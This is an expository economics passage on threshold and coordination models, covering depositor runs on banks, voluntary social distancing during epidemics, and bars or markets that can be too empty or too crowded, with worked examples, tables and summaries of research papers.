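Part of this fits the view that depositors reacted to bad news, because the 22 banks had weaker balance sheets than others. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, also cite work by Jiang and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the banks most exposed to interest rates suffered most that month.

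But weak balance sheets do not explain which of the weak banks suffered runs. Cipriani and colleagues found that many banks with similarly poor finances had no runs, and that the banks that did were disproportionately ones with publicly traded shares. A falling share price is a public signal, so it can move the threshold for withdrawing further than private news of the same quality. However, share prices may also contain information about a bank's health that its accounts lack. If so, depositors could have responded to them without considering what other depositors would do.

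A few large depositors drove the runs, whereas large investors have a steadying effect in mutual funds. One possible reason is that a deposit can be far above the insurance limit and still be a small share of the bank's deposits, so its owner has a lot to lose and little power to prevent a run by staying. Large depositors may also follow the news more closely.

The surviving banks mostly paid departing depositors by borrowing from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks. They did not sell their bonds, so they did not have to accept the low market price. Later they replaced the uninsured deposits with insured ones, on which they paid higher interest.

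### The case that weak banks fail because they are weak

The United States had no federal deposit insurance before 1934, so fear of other depositors' withdrawals should have been most dangerous then. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failing banks usually had rising loan losses for several years and relied increasingly on expensive borrowing. A bank in the worst 5% for solvency and the worst 5% for reliance on expensive borrowing had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years, in both the early and the modern data.

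Runs were common before deposit insurance. Deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13% just before failure in that period, compared with 2% after insurance began. But failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them, and government examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for less than 2% of the failures they classified.

The evidence counts heavily against runs that strike healthy banks at random, such as those that sunspots could trigger in Diamond and Dybvig's model. It is consistent with threshold models such as Goldstein and Pauzner's, in which depositors run only when θ is low, so weak banks fail and strong ones survive. Correia and colleagues accept that their results fit this prediction. The dispute is about banks with θ between 0 and the threshold, which are weak but would have survived if their depositors had stayed.

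The threshold model fits the timing less well. Attentive depositors would leave as soon as θ fell below κ/2, while the bank was still solvent, so outsiders would rarely see depositors still at a bank whose published accounts implied a 25% chance of failure. Correia and colleagues conclude that many depositors are slow to notice trouble, so runs often come after the bank is insolvent. If so, depositors' fear that others will withdraw adds little to the number of failures, although it may determine the day a bank closes.

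### What a failed bank was worth

We would need to know what a failed bank's assets would have paid if nobody had run to separate the two views. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) explain in *Bank Failures* how the amount depositors recover can serve as a substitute. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash, 80 in loans and 90 in deposits. After paying out the cash, it still owes depositors 70, so it is solvent if its loans will bring in at least 70. Suppose also that closing a bank destroys a fifth of the value of its loans, because outsiders are worse at collecting them.

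If the loans would have brought in exactly 70, closure reduces this to 56, and the remaining depositors get 80% of their money. A payout below 80% means the bank was insolvent before anyone ran. A payout between 80% and 100% means the run destroyed a solvent bank. If the loans were worth 87.5 or more, depositors would get all their money back even after closure, and nobody would have a reason to run.

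In the historical data, creditors of failed banks recovered about 75% on average, and recoveries were also low at banks that had suffered runs. In conference slides from July 2026, Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks accounted for at most 7% of failures if closure destroys no value, and at most 20% if it destroys a fifth of a bank's value. These are shares of all failures, including many without runs, so the share among failures with runs must be higher.

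The result depends on how much value closure destroys, which nobody observes directly. If closure destroyed a quarter of a bank's value, a bank that paid out the average 75% would have been just solvent before it closed. Correia and colleagues argue that much of the shortfall came from losses the banks had already suffered but not yet recorded, which would mean closure caused less of it.

Solvency is hard to define for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank. A bank that pays its depositors 1% when market rates are 4% saves three dollars a year on every hundred. This saving can offset losses on its bonds, but only while the depositors stay. The bank's value therefore depends on how many of them leave (A), so its solvency can't be determined separately from the run.

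### Runs that began with a mistake

Records of failed banks leave out banks that survived a run. To include them, Correia and colleagues used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Slightly more than half of the banks survived. This conflicts with the usual versions of the Diamond-Dybvig and Goldstein-Pauzner models, in which a bank always fails after a run.

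Correia and colleagues could also compare runs with bank accounting records for the nationally chartered banks. The weakest tenth of these banks had about a 1.1% chance of a run in a given year, and the strongest tenth less than 0.25%. A run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth, but by only about 10 for the strongest. Strong banks survived runs by borrowing from other banks, getting money from their owners, or closing temporarily while examiners checked their books.

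The kind of news depositors received also mattered. A run on one bank raised the chance of a run at another bank in the same city during the following year by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.4%. Runs that coincided with another run nearby were 14 percentage points less likely than others to end in failure, while runs that occurred when many local businesses were going bankrupt were more likely to end in failure. Local bankruptcies mean that a bank's loans are going bad, and a run on another bank is weaker evidence of this. But a person who joins a run after seeing one at another bank may fear that other depositors will withdraw, or may wrongly believe that her own bank is insolvent too, and newspaper reports seldom show which.

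Correia and colleagues also identified 53 runs on national banks that began with a false report or a misunderstanding. In 1910, a crowd gathered at a Los Angeles bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and people who mistook it for a run started a real one. These cases come closest to an experiment because the trigger was unrelated to θ. About 11% of these banks failed, compared with roughly 40% after other runs, and none of the banks that failed was in the strongest third.

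The banks that did fail had hidden losses. A bank in Clovis, New Mexico, closed after a false rumour in 1924, and its depositors recovered only 29% of their money. This suggests that false news alone rarely destroyed a sound bank, although the people in these queues had clearly reacted to other people's withdrawals. To test whether κ sets the threshold, we would need to compare how many depositors withdrew their money after similar rumours at banks with more and less cash, and 53 cases are too few for that.

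## Going out during an epidemic

During an epidemic, each person chooses between going out, which is the risky action, and staying at home. The other people who go out may infect her, but they are also the friends, colleagues and shopkeepers who make going out worthwhile. Suppose that

- payoff of going out = v − c − kA + sA
- payoff of staying at home = 0

Here v is a person's own benefit from going out, which varies evenly across the population from 0 to 1, and c is a cost everyone pays, such as a bus fare. If everyone else is out, a person's expected loss from infection is k and the value of the others' company is s. So e₁ = s − k and e₀ = 0.

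Everyone knows the size of the danger in this example, and people differ only in v, so the threshold is a level of personal benefit instead of a signal. If everyone with a benefit above the threshold goes out, A is 1 minus the threshold. The person exactly at the threshold must get zero from going out, which gives

- threshold = (c + k − s) / (1 + k − s)

The table shows the threshold for three values of k − s, before and after the fare rises by 0.05.

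| k − s | Threshold if c = 0.6 | Threshold if c = 0.65 | Share who stop going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.825 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |

When k − s is zero, the higher fare keeps 5% of the population at home and nobody else reacts. When company matters more than infection, the absence of those 5% lowers the value of going out by 0.025 for everyone else. Another 2.5% then stay home, followed by another 1.25%, and so on until 10% have stopped going out. When infection matters more, each person who stays home makes going out safer for the rest, so only 2.5% stop going out before the lower risk offsets half of the fare increase. In general, complements amplify a shock and substitutes dampen it, because the threshold moves by 1/(1 + k − s) times the change in c.

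A planner who counted people's effects on one another would choose different thresholds from the ones people choose for themselves. With k − s = 1, the planner would set the threshold at 0.87 instead of 0.8, so that 13% of people went out instead of 20%. With k − s = −0.5, the planner would send everyone out, whereas only 80% go out by choice.

If company matters enough, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, when c is 1.2 and k − s is −1.5, nobody wants to go out alone, because even the largest personal benefit is smaller than the cost. But if everybody is out, even a person with no benefit of her own gets a payoff of 0.3 from going out. So "all go out" and "all stay home" are both equilibria. The threshold of 0.6 given by the formula is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance moves the population away from it, as at the crossing point in Schelling's weapons example.

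People may also differ in how much an infection would harm them. In *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks* (2020), people choose among several levels of activity, and those whose loss from infection is above a level's cut-off choose a lower level. A person's cut-offs rise as the people around them become healthier.

Bank panics and the spread of disease are both called contagion, but they can affect incentives in opposite ways. Depositors have more reason to withdraw when they expect others to withdraw, whereas people in an epidemic have less reason to stay at home when they expect others to stay at home, because going out is safer. The exception is people who mainly wanted to go out to see those others.

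### When other people are only a danger

Most economic models of epidemics set s to zero. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, assume that people value going to a restaurant or an office whether or not others are there, but can catch the disease only from people they meet. Going out then has a negative externality and the choices are substitutes, as with the boats on the lake. In the model of public announcements, the pandemic was also a case of negative r, but the harm fell equally on people who stayed at home.

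In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, people don't know whether they are infected, and the possibility of a cure gives them a reason to put off getting ill. They weigh the pleasure of going out against the risk to themselves, but ignore the risk of infecting others. Farboodi and colleagues fitted the model to American data and compared deaths up to 1 July 2020 under different kinds of behaviour.

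| Behaviour | American deaths by 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 1,925,000 |
| People protect only themselves | 564,000 |
| What actually happened | 129,000 |
| Best policy | 5,500 |

Self-interest alone prevents about 70% of the deaths. However, self-interested people cut their activity only once the risk to them is noticeable. The best policy cuts activity by about 40% immediately and keeps restrictions in place for years or until there is a cure. The expected total cost of the epidemic, including the cost of staying at home, is $12,700 per person with self-interested behaviour and $8,100 under the best policy. In the April version of the same paper, Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020) also show that the gap disappears if people are perfectly altruistic.

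A simple example, following the method of McAdams (2020) in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, a review of such models, shows how self-interest limits an epidemic without ending it. Suppose an infected person is ill for ten days and would infect 2.5 others if everyone were susceptible (uninfected and not immune). A susceptible person who goes out then has a daily risk of infection equal to a quarter of the infected share of the population. Suppose also that she would accept 400 days at home to avoid an infection. If 1% of people are infected, her daily risk is 0.25%, so the expected harm of going out equals one day at home. She therefore goes out if the infected share is below 1% and stays at home if it is above.

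In this example, infected people know that they are infected and have no selfish reason to stay at home. The share of people infected rises to 1% and then levels off. If it rose further, all susceptible people would stay at home and infections would fall. If it fell, everyone would go out and infections would rise again. About 41% of susceptible people must go out at first to keep the share at 1%. As more people become immune, the rest can go out more often, and after about 580 days everyone does. McAdams calls this long middle phase epidemic limbo. By the end, 68% of people have been infected. If nobody had changed their behaviour, 89% would have been infected, with 23% infected at the peak.

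Toxvaerd (2020), in *Equilibrium Social Distancing*, found the same broad pattern when people look ahead. Distancing starts when the infected share reaches a threshold, and it lowers the peak and prolongs the epidemic. A more infectious or more harmful disease has a lower peak, because people start staying at home sooner. In the example, if infection were as bad as 800 days at home, the threshold would be 0.5%. McAdams points out that the infected share must slowly fall during the middle phase, rather than stay constant as Toxvaerd stated. People who have almost reached the end without an infection have more to lose, so they accept less risk.

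During the limbo phase, susceptible people gain nothing from being allowed out because the expected harm cancels the benefit, just as traffic cancels the value of a trip after a blizzard. McAdams notes that a complete lockdown would be better for them, since they would be no worse off while it lasted and fewer people would be infected when it ended.

Voluntary distancing avoids only part of the cost of an epidemic, even when people greatly fear the disease. *Nash epidemics* (2024) gives formulas for the total cost of infections and distancing in an epidemic that runs its course. For a very harmful disease with 2.5 infections per case, the average cost per person is 0.89 times the cost of an infection if nobody changes their behaviour, and 0.72 times with voluntary distancing. With 1.5 infections per case, distancing lowers the average from 0.58 to 0.36.

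A little altruism among infected people could do far more. An infected person who goes out early in the epidemic infects someone every four days on average. She will stay home if she would give up more than four days of going out to avoid infecting another person. Four days is 1% of what she would give up to avoid being infected herself. If every infected person felt this way, the outbreak would die out quickly. But this works only if people know when they are infected, and COVID-19 often spreads before symptoms appear.

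### How safer meetings can lead to more infections

Masks and better ventilation make each meeting less dangerous, so people go out more. Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, asks when this reaction is strong enough to raise the number of infections. In the basic model, people choose how active to be without knowing whether they are susceptible or infected. Safer meetings then raise infections when people have already cut their activity by more than half.

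Suppose people have cut their activity to a third of its normal level, and masks then reduce the chance of transmission at each meeting by 10%. People respond by going out about 7% more. The number of meetings rises by about 15%, because both people in each possible meeting go out more, and infections rise by about 3%. If activity had been at 90% of normal, the same masks would have reduced infections by about 8%. Measures to make meetings safer are therefore most likely to increase infections near the peak of a severe epidemic, unless something else keeps people at home. With parameters chosen to resemble COVID-19, Dasaratha finds that this can happen when each case would lead to 7 infections without distancing, but not when it would lead to 2.5.

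Dasaratha also extends the model so that the pleasure of going out depends on how many others are out. As in the bus fare example, complements amplify people's reactions and substitutes weaken them.

Expected medical advances also change behaviour before they arrive. In McAdams's review, people who expect a perfect vaccine on a known date are most careful just before that date, because they have nearly escaped infection. If they expect a perfect treatment instead, they are least careful just before it arrives, because anyone infected then will soon be cured.

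### Whom people meet

Whether going out raises other people's risk depends on how people meet and on what infected people do. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 people are infected and all 10 go out. A walker in the park who passes people at random will pass the same number of infected people however many healthy people stay home, so her risk today doesn't depend on other healthy people's choices. Those choices affect her only later, by changing how many people become infected.

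Now suppose that the same 100 people play basketball, and a player who turns up always finds a game. If everyone plays, 10% of the people she meets are infected. If half of the healthy players stay at home, 10 of the remaining 55 are infected, so the share rises to 18%. McAdams uses this example to illustrate Michael Kremer's 1996 model of HIV. Healthy people who stay at home make going out riskier for the others, so going out is a complement among healthy people, and the model can have several equilibria even though nobody values company for its own sake.

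If nobody knows who is infected, infected people stay at home as often as everyone else. Someone who goes out then meets fewer infected people when more people stay at home, so going out is a strategic substitute. Farboodi and colleagues argue that a model of chance encounters is right for COVID-19, and that one with a fixed number of partners might suit HIV better.

### When people go out to see one another

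McAdams (2020), in *Nash SIR*, added the value of company to a model in which people don't know that they are infected until they have symptoms. ("SIR" stands for susceptible, infected and recovered, the three groups in the standard model of an epidemic.) If staying at home means avoiding everyone, a healthy person's benefit from a day is

- at home: a₀
- out: a₀ + a₁ + a₂A

The number a₁ is the value of going out even if the streets are empty, for example to take a walk, and a₂ is the value of being with others. Better video calls would raise a₀ and lower a₂. The risk of infection also grows with A, because infectious people without symptoms stay at home as often as others do. If k is the loss from infection that a person expects when everyone is out, the payoff gap is

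- payoff gap = a₁ + a₂A − kA

When infection is rare, k is smaller than a₂, so the actions are complements. As infection spreads, k rises above a₂ and they become substitutes. The externality on people who go out changes sign at the same point. Early on, they are worse off when others stay at home, but later they gain because going out is safer. People who have recovered and are immune always gain when others go out.

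McAdams proves that at each date, including in the early phase, there is only one equilibrium in which all people who have not yet been ill behave alike. When no one else is out, going out brings neither company nor danger. So when company outweighs danger, going out is worth at least a₁ whatever others do, and everyone goes out. When danger outweighs company, the actions are substitutes, and there is again only one symmetric equilibrium.

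The result is different if infected people know they are infected and go out anyway, as in the models with epidemic limbo. A healthy person's risk then doesn't depend on how many other healthy people go out, but the company available still does. The table compares the two cases, using the harm from the earlier example and setting both a₁ and a₂ to that example's cost of a day at home. The second column leaves out the value of company.

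| Infected share | Share out if nobody knows who is infected, no value of company | Share out if nobody knows who is infected, with company | Healthy people out if infected people know and go out, with company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all | all | all |
| 1.5% | 67% | all | all or none |
| 3% | 33% | 50% | none |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | none |

In the last column, both "all healthy people go out" and "none do" are equilibria whenever the infected share is between about 1% and 2%. This is the same problem as in the market, where traders wanted to open only if others did. If people had slightly different private estimates of the infected share, the same reasoning would apply on any given day, and people would go out if their estimate was below 1.5%.

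McAdams's review describes how an epidemic can develop in this case. If people keep going out for as long as that is an equilibrium, infections rise to 2%. When some people then start to stay at home, going out loses value for the rest, so everyone stays at home and infections fall sharply, with no long intermediate period. If people go out only for company, so that a₁ is zero, they could all stay at home for as long as there is any virus left. A planner could then raise welfare by paying some people to go out.

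### Why an epidemic can take more than one path

The table treats the harm from an infection as fixed, but the harm depends on what happens later in the epidemic. If a person expects to be infected within a few weeks anyway, avoiding infection today gains her little. If she expects others to be careful until a vaccine arrives, avoiding infection today may mean she never catches the disease. People's choices each day therefore depend on how they expect the epidemic to develop, and those choices also affect how it develops.

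In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, only one path of the epidemic is consistent with the expectations that produce it. McAdams finds that there may be several such paths when the benefit of going out depends on how many others go out, even though each day has only one symmetric equilibrium for a given harm from infection. To find them all, McAdams starts from each possible state of the epidemic on the day a vaccine arrives and runs the equations backwards. A path is an equilibrium if it leads back to the actual start of the outbreak. When there are several equilibrium paths, a political leader's statements can affect the number of deaths by changing which path people expect.

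McAdams, Song and Zou (2023) proved in *Equilibrium social activity during an epidemic* that a simpler model can have several paths. In this model, infected people know they are infected, never recover and keep going out, while births add new susceptible people. If company has no value, there is one path, which reaches a steady state. People born into that state are no better off than if they were forbidden to go out, for the same reason as in epidemic limbo. If company has value and the disease is severe enough, there are always many paths, and on some of them healthy people's activity keeps rising and falling.

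For every path on which the epidemic reaches a steady state, there is another on which it never does and people are better off. In one numerical example, about 90% of the population is infected in the steady state, but only about 20% is infected in the long run on some of the other paths. If people don't value company, a measure that makes the disease slightly less infectious gives no lasting benefit, because people go out more until the gain is gone. If they do, the measure can raise welfare permanently when the epidemic never settles down.

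McAdams warns in *Nash SIR* that models ignoring the benefit of others' company could mislead governments, because in those models it is always right to discourage going out. Early in an epidemic, people benefit on a given day from others' going out, but that doesn't mean a government should encourage it. Each early infection leads to many later ones, which is why the best policy in the model of Farboodi and colleagues discourages going out from the start.

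People who can work from home lose little by staying there, so they stop going out early. Others keep going out and are more likely to have been infected, which gives them even less reason to stay home later. McAdams suggests that an epidemic could therefore deepen inequality.

McAdams notes that precautions such as wearing a mask while out are always substitutes, because one person's precautions make others' less necessary, and that they also encourage people to go out. The review describes Salanié and Treich's result that a small tax on precautions can raise welfare if they protect only the person who takes them. People who feel less protected go out less, which benefits everyone else.

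### What people did in 2020

Farboodi and colleagues used location data from mobile phones to study how Americans reacted to COVID-19. In the April version of their paper, they found that visits to shops and other businesses began to fall about ten days before the first major stay-at-home orders, which came around 20 March 2020. By the end of March, visits had settled at about half their early-March level. The time people spent outside their homes, and the share who left home at all, fell by 20–30%. The decline was similar across states.

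The July revision adds that activity began to recover before governments lifted restrictions, in places where infections had passed their peak or stayed low. It also reports that in most places the average number of people each case infected stayed close to one after the peak. Both findings fit the limbo pattern, in which people go out more as the danger falls, which keeps the disease circulating. Farboodi and colleagues also found that the orders reduced activity further, so fear of infection was not the only cause of the decline.

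The data are evidence that people responded to danger, but not of how they responded to one another. Activity fell by 30% in the week of 13 March, when the government declared a national emergency, while the model of self-interested behaviour predicted a 40% fall over four weeks. Complements could explain why the fall was faster than predicted, because people have less reason to go to an office or a shopping street that others have left. But a sudden change in everyone's estimate of the danger could have had the same effect.

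An experiment can control the payoffs. Gallo, Halatova and Langtry (2020), in *Fines and progressive ideology promote social distancing*, recruited 400 Americans in May 2020 to play an online game in groups of five. In each round, players chose whether to distance, which cost 35 points. The computer picked one player at random to be exposed to the disease. An exposed player always became infected if she had not distanced, and had a 50% chance of infection if she had. The disease then passed between connected players who had not distanced. Those who stayed healthy received 100 points.

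In some groups, every player was connected to every other, and the chance of transmission along each connection was 65%. The average payoff from distancing in these groups was 55 points, whatever the others did. The payoff from not distancing depended on them:

| Others who do not distance | Average payoff from not distancing | With a fine of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 67 | 52 |
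| 2 | 48 | 33 |
| 3 | 26 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | −12 |

Not distancing has a negative externality in this game, and the choices are substitutes, so a player gains less from distancing when more of the others do it. If players care only about their average points, three of the five distance in equilibrium, but the group's total is slightly higher if four do. The fine raises the number who distance to four, which gives the group its highest total.

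Each group played 20 rounds without intervention, then 20 more either with the fine or after watching a three-minute video about how not distancing harms others. The fine raised distancing significantly, but the video had only a marginal effect. Gallo and colleagues also found that conservatives distanced less than progressives, by an amount similar to the effect of the fine.

In other groups, one central player was connected to the other four, who had no connections to one another. The central players distanced more than the players around them, and more than players in the fully connected groups, who had just as many connections. Gallo and colleagues attribute this to people's awareness that they could be superspreaders. Concern for others may have played a part, but self-interest alone would produce the same result when transmission is likely. If the central player distances, the others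 can safely choose not to, and if none of them distance, she is better off distancing.

Players never learned what the others had chosen and could respond only to their own guesses, so the experiment does not directly test how people react to one another.

### When self-interest is enough

The standard models predict too little distancing, but *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) presents an exception. It studies a disease from which nobody recovers. A vaccine will arrive on a known date and end all further infection. Until then, staying at home protects an uninfected person completely but lowers their payoff by a fixed amount each day. Infected people have no reason to stay at home, so they keep going out.

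Suppose 2% of people are infected at the start, infections double about once a week at first, the vaccine will arrive in almost nine weeks, and a week at home is about 12% as bad as an infection. In equilibrium, everyone goes out for about four and a half weeks, until 32% are infected. The uninfected then stay at home for the remaining four weeks. They don't start earlier because the risk of infection is too low to justify it. When they do start, the risk is 22% a week. If an infection is a loss of 1, staying at home until the vaccine arrives is a loss of 0.48, which an infected person avoids. Infection therefore makes a person worse off by 0.52, so her expected loss from another week out is 0.22 × 0.52, or about 0.12, the same as from a week at home.

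Olson and Reluga prove that nobody gains by choosing a different date, and that this date is also best for the whole population. The average cost per person, including the cost of staying at home, is 0.64 times the cost of an infection, compared with 0.89 if nobody stayed at home.

People who catch the disease can pass it on, and the players ignore that, but when everyone else goes home on the same date, a small change in one player's date has almost no effect on the others. If she stays out slightly longer than they do and catches the disease, she can't infect anyone, because all the other uninfected people are safely at home. If she goes home slightly earlier, she might avoid an infection that she would have passed on, but the others are about to go home too, so she would have had almost no time to infect them. There is still a negative externality when people are out together, but it vanishes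 at the only margin on which they choose, the date they go home.

The result depends on the model's assumption that staying at home gives full protection. If protection were only partial, a person infected at the last moment could still infect people at home, and her choice would affect them. The model also assumes that the planner controls only when uninfected people go home. If the 2% who were infected at the start could isolate themselves until the vaccine arrived, at the same cost per week, the outbreak would end at once and the average cost would be 0.04 instead of 0.64.

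Olson and Reluga expect that their results will not fully carry over to diseases from which people recover. In their model, the share of infected people never falls, so the danger only grows, and each person only has to choose one date to stop going out. With recovery, the danger rises and then falls. People go back out while others can still catch the disease, and avoiding one infection today can prevent many later.

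## Places and markets that can be too empty or too crowded

In McAdams's model of an epidemic, the other people out on a given day are on balance either good company or a danger, however many there are. In a bar, by contrast, the first few customers make the place more attractive and later ones make it less so. New markets can work the same way, because a few firms may help one another by attracting customers, but a large number of firms will have to share those customers.

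Karp, Lee and Mason (2003), in *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, modelled the bar, and a journal published a revised version in 2007. Staying at home pays zero, and

- payoff of going = θ + f(A)

where θ is the quality of the music and A is the share of people who go. The function f is zero for an empty bar, rises at first, and has a single peak. Their main example is

- f(A) = A − bA²

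where b is the strength of crowding. The externality on people in the bar, e₁, is the slope of f, which is 1 − 2bA. Going is therefore a strategic complement until A reaches 1/(2b) and a substitute after that. If b is 1, the bar is best when half full, which adds 0.25 to everyone's payoff, and a packed bar is as bad as an empty one. If b is 0.5 or less, the bar never gets too crowded.

### When everyone knows how good the music is

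Suppose that b is 1 and everyone knows that θ is −0.16. The music is bad enough that nobody would go alone, so an empty bar is an equilibrium. If 20% go, their company is worth 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, which exactly makes up for the music. People are then indifferent between going and staying home, so this is an equilibrium too. The same is true if 80% go.

The equilibrium at 20% is unstable. If a few more people turn up, the bar improves and attracts others, and if a few people leave, it gets worse and empties. The equilibrium at 80% is stable because extra visitors make the bar too crowded, and some people leave until attendance returns to 80%. An empty bar is also stable, since one or two visitors aren't enough to make it worth a visit.

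The stable equilibrium with visitors exists only if θ is at least −0.25, because company can't make up for music worse than that. As θ rises from −0.25 to 0, the share of people who go grows from 50% to 100%. Until everyone goes to the bar, visitors are no better off than if they had stayed at home. With θ at −0.16, each visitor would gain 0.09 if only half the population went.

If people only lowered one another's payoffs, as with the boats on the lake, each θ would have just one equilibrium crowd size. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) proves a much more general result for games in which each player chooses one of several actions and the payoff of each action falls as more people choose it. Players know the payoffs but may differ in how much they like each action and dislike crowds. If the population is large, the share choosing each action is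 the same in every equilibrium.

With two actions, a second equilibrium cannot have a larger share choosing the first action. That action would be more crowded and the other less crowded, so nobody would have a new reason to switch to it. Milchtaich assumes that every action becomes strictly worse as more people choose it, which is not true of staying at home. With two actions, though, the argument only requires the payoff gap to fall as A rises.

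The shares do not always determine who does what. Suppose locals and tourists are both exactly indifferent between two beaches at the current crowd sizes. Some locals could then swap places with the same number of tourists, and the result would still be an equilibrium. Milchtaich proves that such coincidences are exceptional, which is what "generic" means in the title.

Small crowding games often have several equilibria. If three traders choose among three street corners and sharing a corner is ruinous, every arrangement with one trader on each corner is an equilibrium. A trader may prefer another's corner, but she would have to share it if she moved there. In a large population, one person's move does not noticeably change the crowd, so people can move to a better place without spoiling it.

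### The threshold for a general f

Now suppose that each person gets a private signal of θ with uniform noise between −ε and ε. If everyone goes when their signal is above a threshold k, a person whose signal is exactly k considers every value of A equally likely, for the same reason as the traders in the market. She expects the music to be worth k and the company to be worth the average of f over all crowd sizes. She is indifferent when these add up to zero, so

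- threshold = −∫₀¹ f(A) dA

For f(A) = A − bA², the integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2 − b/3, so the threshold is b/3 − 1/2. It rises from −0.5 when b is 0 to −0.25 when b is 0.75, so people are more demanding about the music when crowding bothers them more.

A planner who had to choose one threshold for everybody would choose a different one. When a crowd of size A grows slightly, each new visitor gets f(A), and the existing visitors together gain or lose A times the slope of f. The average of this sum over all crowd sizes is f(1), the value of a packed bar, so the planner's threshold is −f(1).

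| b | Value of a packed bar, f(1) | Players' threshold | Planner's threshold | Smallest ε for a threshold equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.5 | any |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | any |
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.55 |

People go too rarely when b is below 0.75 and too often when it is above. The last column shows that the threshold also stops being reliable at 0.75.

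### Why a better signal can keep people away

As on the lake, the threshold is an equilibrium only if people with better signals also want to go. The next table shows what happens when b is 1, ε is 0.05, and each person goes if their signal is above −0.167.

| Signal | Average share she expects to find there | Expected payoff from going |
|---|---|---|
| −0.167 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.15 | 65% | 0.004 |
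| −0.12 | 86% | −0.028 |
| −0.07 | 100% | −0.069 |
| −0.03 | 100% | −0.03 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 |

A person with a signal of −0.07 has better news about the music than a person with a signal of −0.15. But she also knows that almost everyone else has had good enough news to go, so she expects a packed bar and would rather stay at home. Everybody with a signal between about −0.14 and 0 would also rather stay at home.

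A person whose signal is more than 2ε above the threshold is certain to find the bar packed, so she gets f(1) from the company. A person at the threshold expects the average of f. If f(1) is lower than that average, better music must make up the difference. But when ε is small, a signal just over 2ε above the threshold indicates almost the same music as a signal at the threshold. A threshold equilibrium can therefore exist at every noise level only if f(1) is at least the average of f. For f(A) = A − bA², this requires 1 − b ≥ 1/2 − b/3, or b ≤ 0.75.

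The condition is also sufficient in this example. As on the lake, a slightly better signal replaces the emptiest bars in a person's range of possibilities with packed ones. If b is at most 0.75, a packed bar is at least as good as the average of those emptier ones, however many she replaces, so she is more willing to go. (The printed calculation in the working paper omits a term here, but the limit of 0.75 is correct.)

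The threshold can therefore survive some crowding. When b is 0.7, for example, the bar gets worse once more than 71% of people are there, but the threshold survives however precise the signals are. At the threshold state, an empty bar isn't worth visiting and a packed one is, so the payoff gap changes sign only once as A rises. The threshold for Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors survives because their payoff gap also changes sign only once. When b is between 0.75 and 1.5, the gap at the threshold state is negative for an empty bar, positive for a moderately full one, and negative again for a packed one. When b is above 1.5, even an empty bar is worth visiting at that state, but a packed one isn't.

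For b above 0.75, there must be enough noise that 2ε is at least b − 1 + 3/(16b), which gives the last column of the earlier table. Karp and colleagues also show that, for any f, it is enough for 2ε to be at least the drop in f from its peak to its value when the bar is packed. With b at 1, this simpler condition requires an ε of 0.125, although 0.094 is enough. On the lake, where f falls throughout, it becomes the familiar condition 2ε ≥ |r|.

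### What people do when the threshold fails

Without a threshold equilibrium, people may go to the bar on some signals and stay at home on some better ones. If nobody randomises, the signals on which people go form separate bands, which Karp and colleagues call islands. At signals below −f(1), a packed bar isn't worth visiting, so no band there can be longer than 4ε. A person in the middle of a longer band would know that everybody else's signal was also in the band and that the bar would be packed.

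Each band must also lie within 2ε of the next one, or of the signals so good that people always go. If a band were more isolated, people at its lower and upper edges would expect the same distribution of crowd sizes, because the band would look the same from both sides. But those at the upper edge expect better music, so the two groups could not both be indifferent. With precise signals, the bands are therefore short and close together, and tiny differences in what people hear about the music determine whether they go.

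Karp and colleagues proved that there is no equilibrium in which people randomise with a probability of going that rises steadily with their signal. Such an equilibrium might seem natural, since the crowd in the stable equilibrium with known θ grows steadily with θ.

1. People who randomise must be indifferent between going and staying at home. If one of them has a signal that is higher by d, she expects music that is better by d, so she must expect company that is worse by d.
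2. Her range of possible states has moved up by d, so for her company to be worse by exactly d, f must be lower by 2ε in the state at the top of her range than in the state at the bottom.
3. Take the person with the lowest signal on which anybody goes. At the bottom of her range the bar is empty and f is zero. At the top, f must be −2ε, so the bar is badly overcrowded.
4. A person with a slightly better signal has a few visitors at the bottom of her range, which makes the bar better there. It must then also be better at the top of her range. Since the bar is overcrowded in that state, it can only improve if fewer people go.

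The crowd must therefore shrink somewhere as the music improves, which can't happen if everyone is more likely to go when their signal is higher. When a packed bar is at least as good as an empty one, f is never negative, so people can't randomise over just one range of signals.

Karp and colleagues solved a version of the game on a computer to see which of these patterns might occur. In most of their calculations, θ had 50 to 60 equally spaced possible values, and each signal equaled θ or one of the values next to it.

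| Strength of crowding (b) | Equilibria they found |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | a threshold |
| slightly above 0.75 | a single band of signals below those on which everyone goes |
| slightly below 0.83 | the single band, and others in which people randomise |
| above 0.83 | several, all with randomising |

In the equilibria with randomising, the probability of going never rose steadily with the signal, and in some it fell to zero between ranges of signals on which people might go. The results agree with the proofs, including on the switch at 0.75. But the grid is coarse, and Karp and colleagues warn that the results may not hold when θ can take any value. The figure of 0.83 in particular has not been proved.

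### Whether there is always an equilibrium

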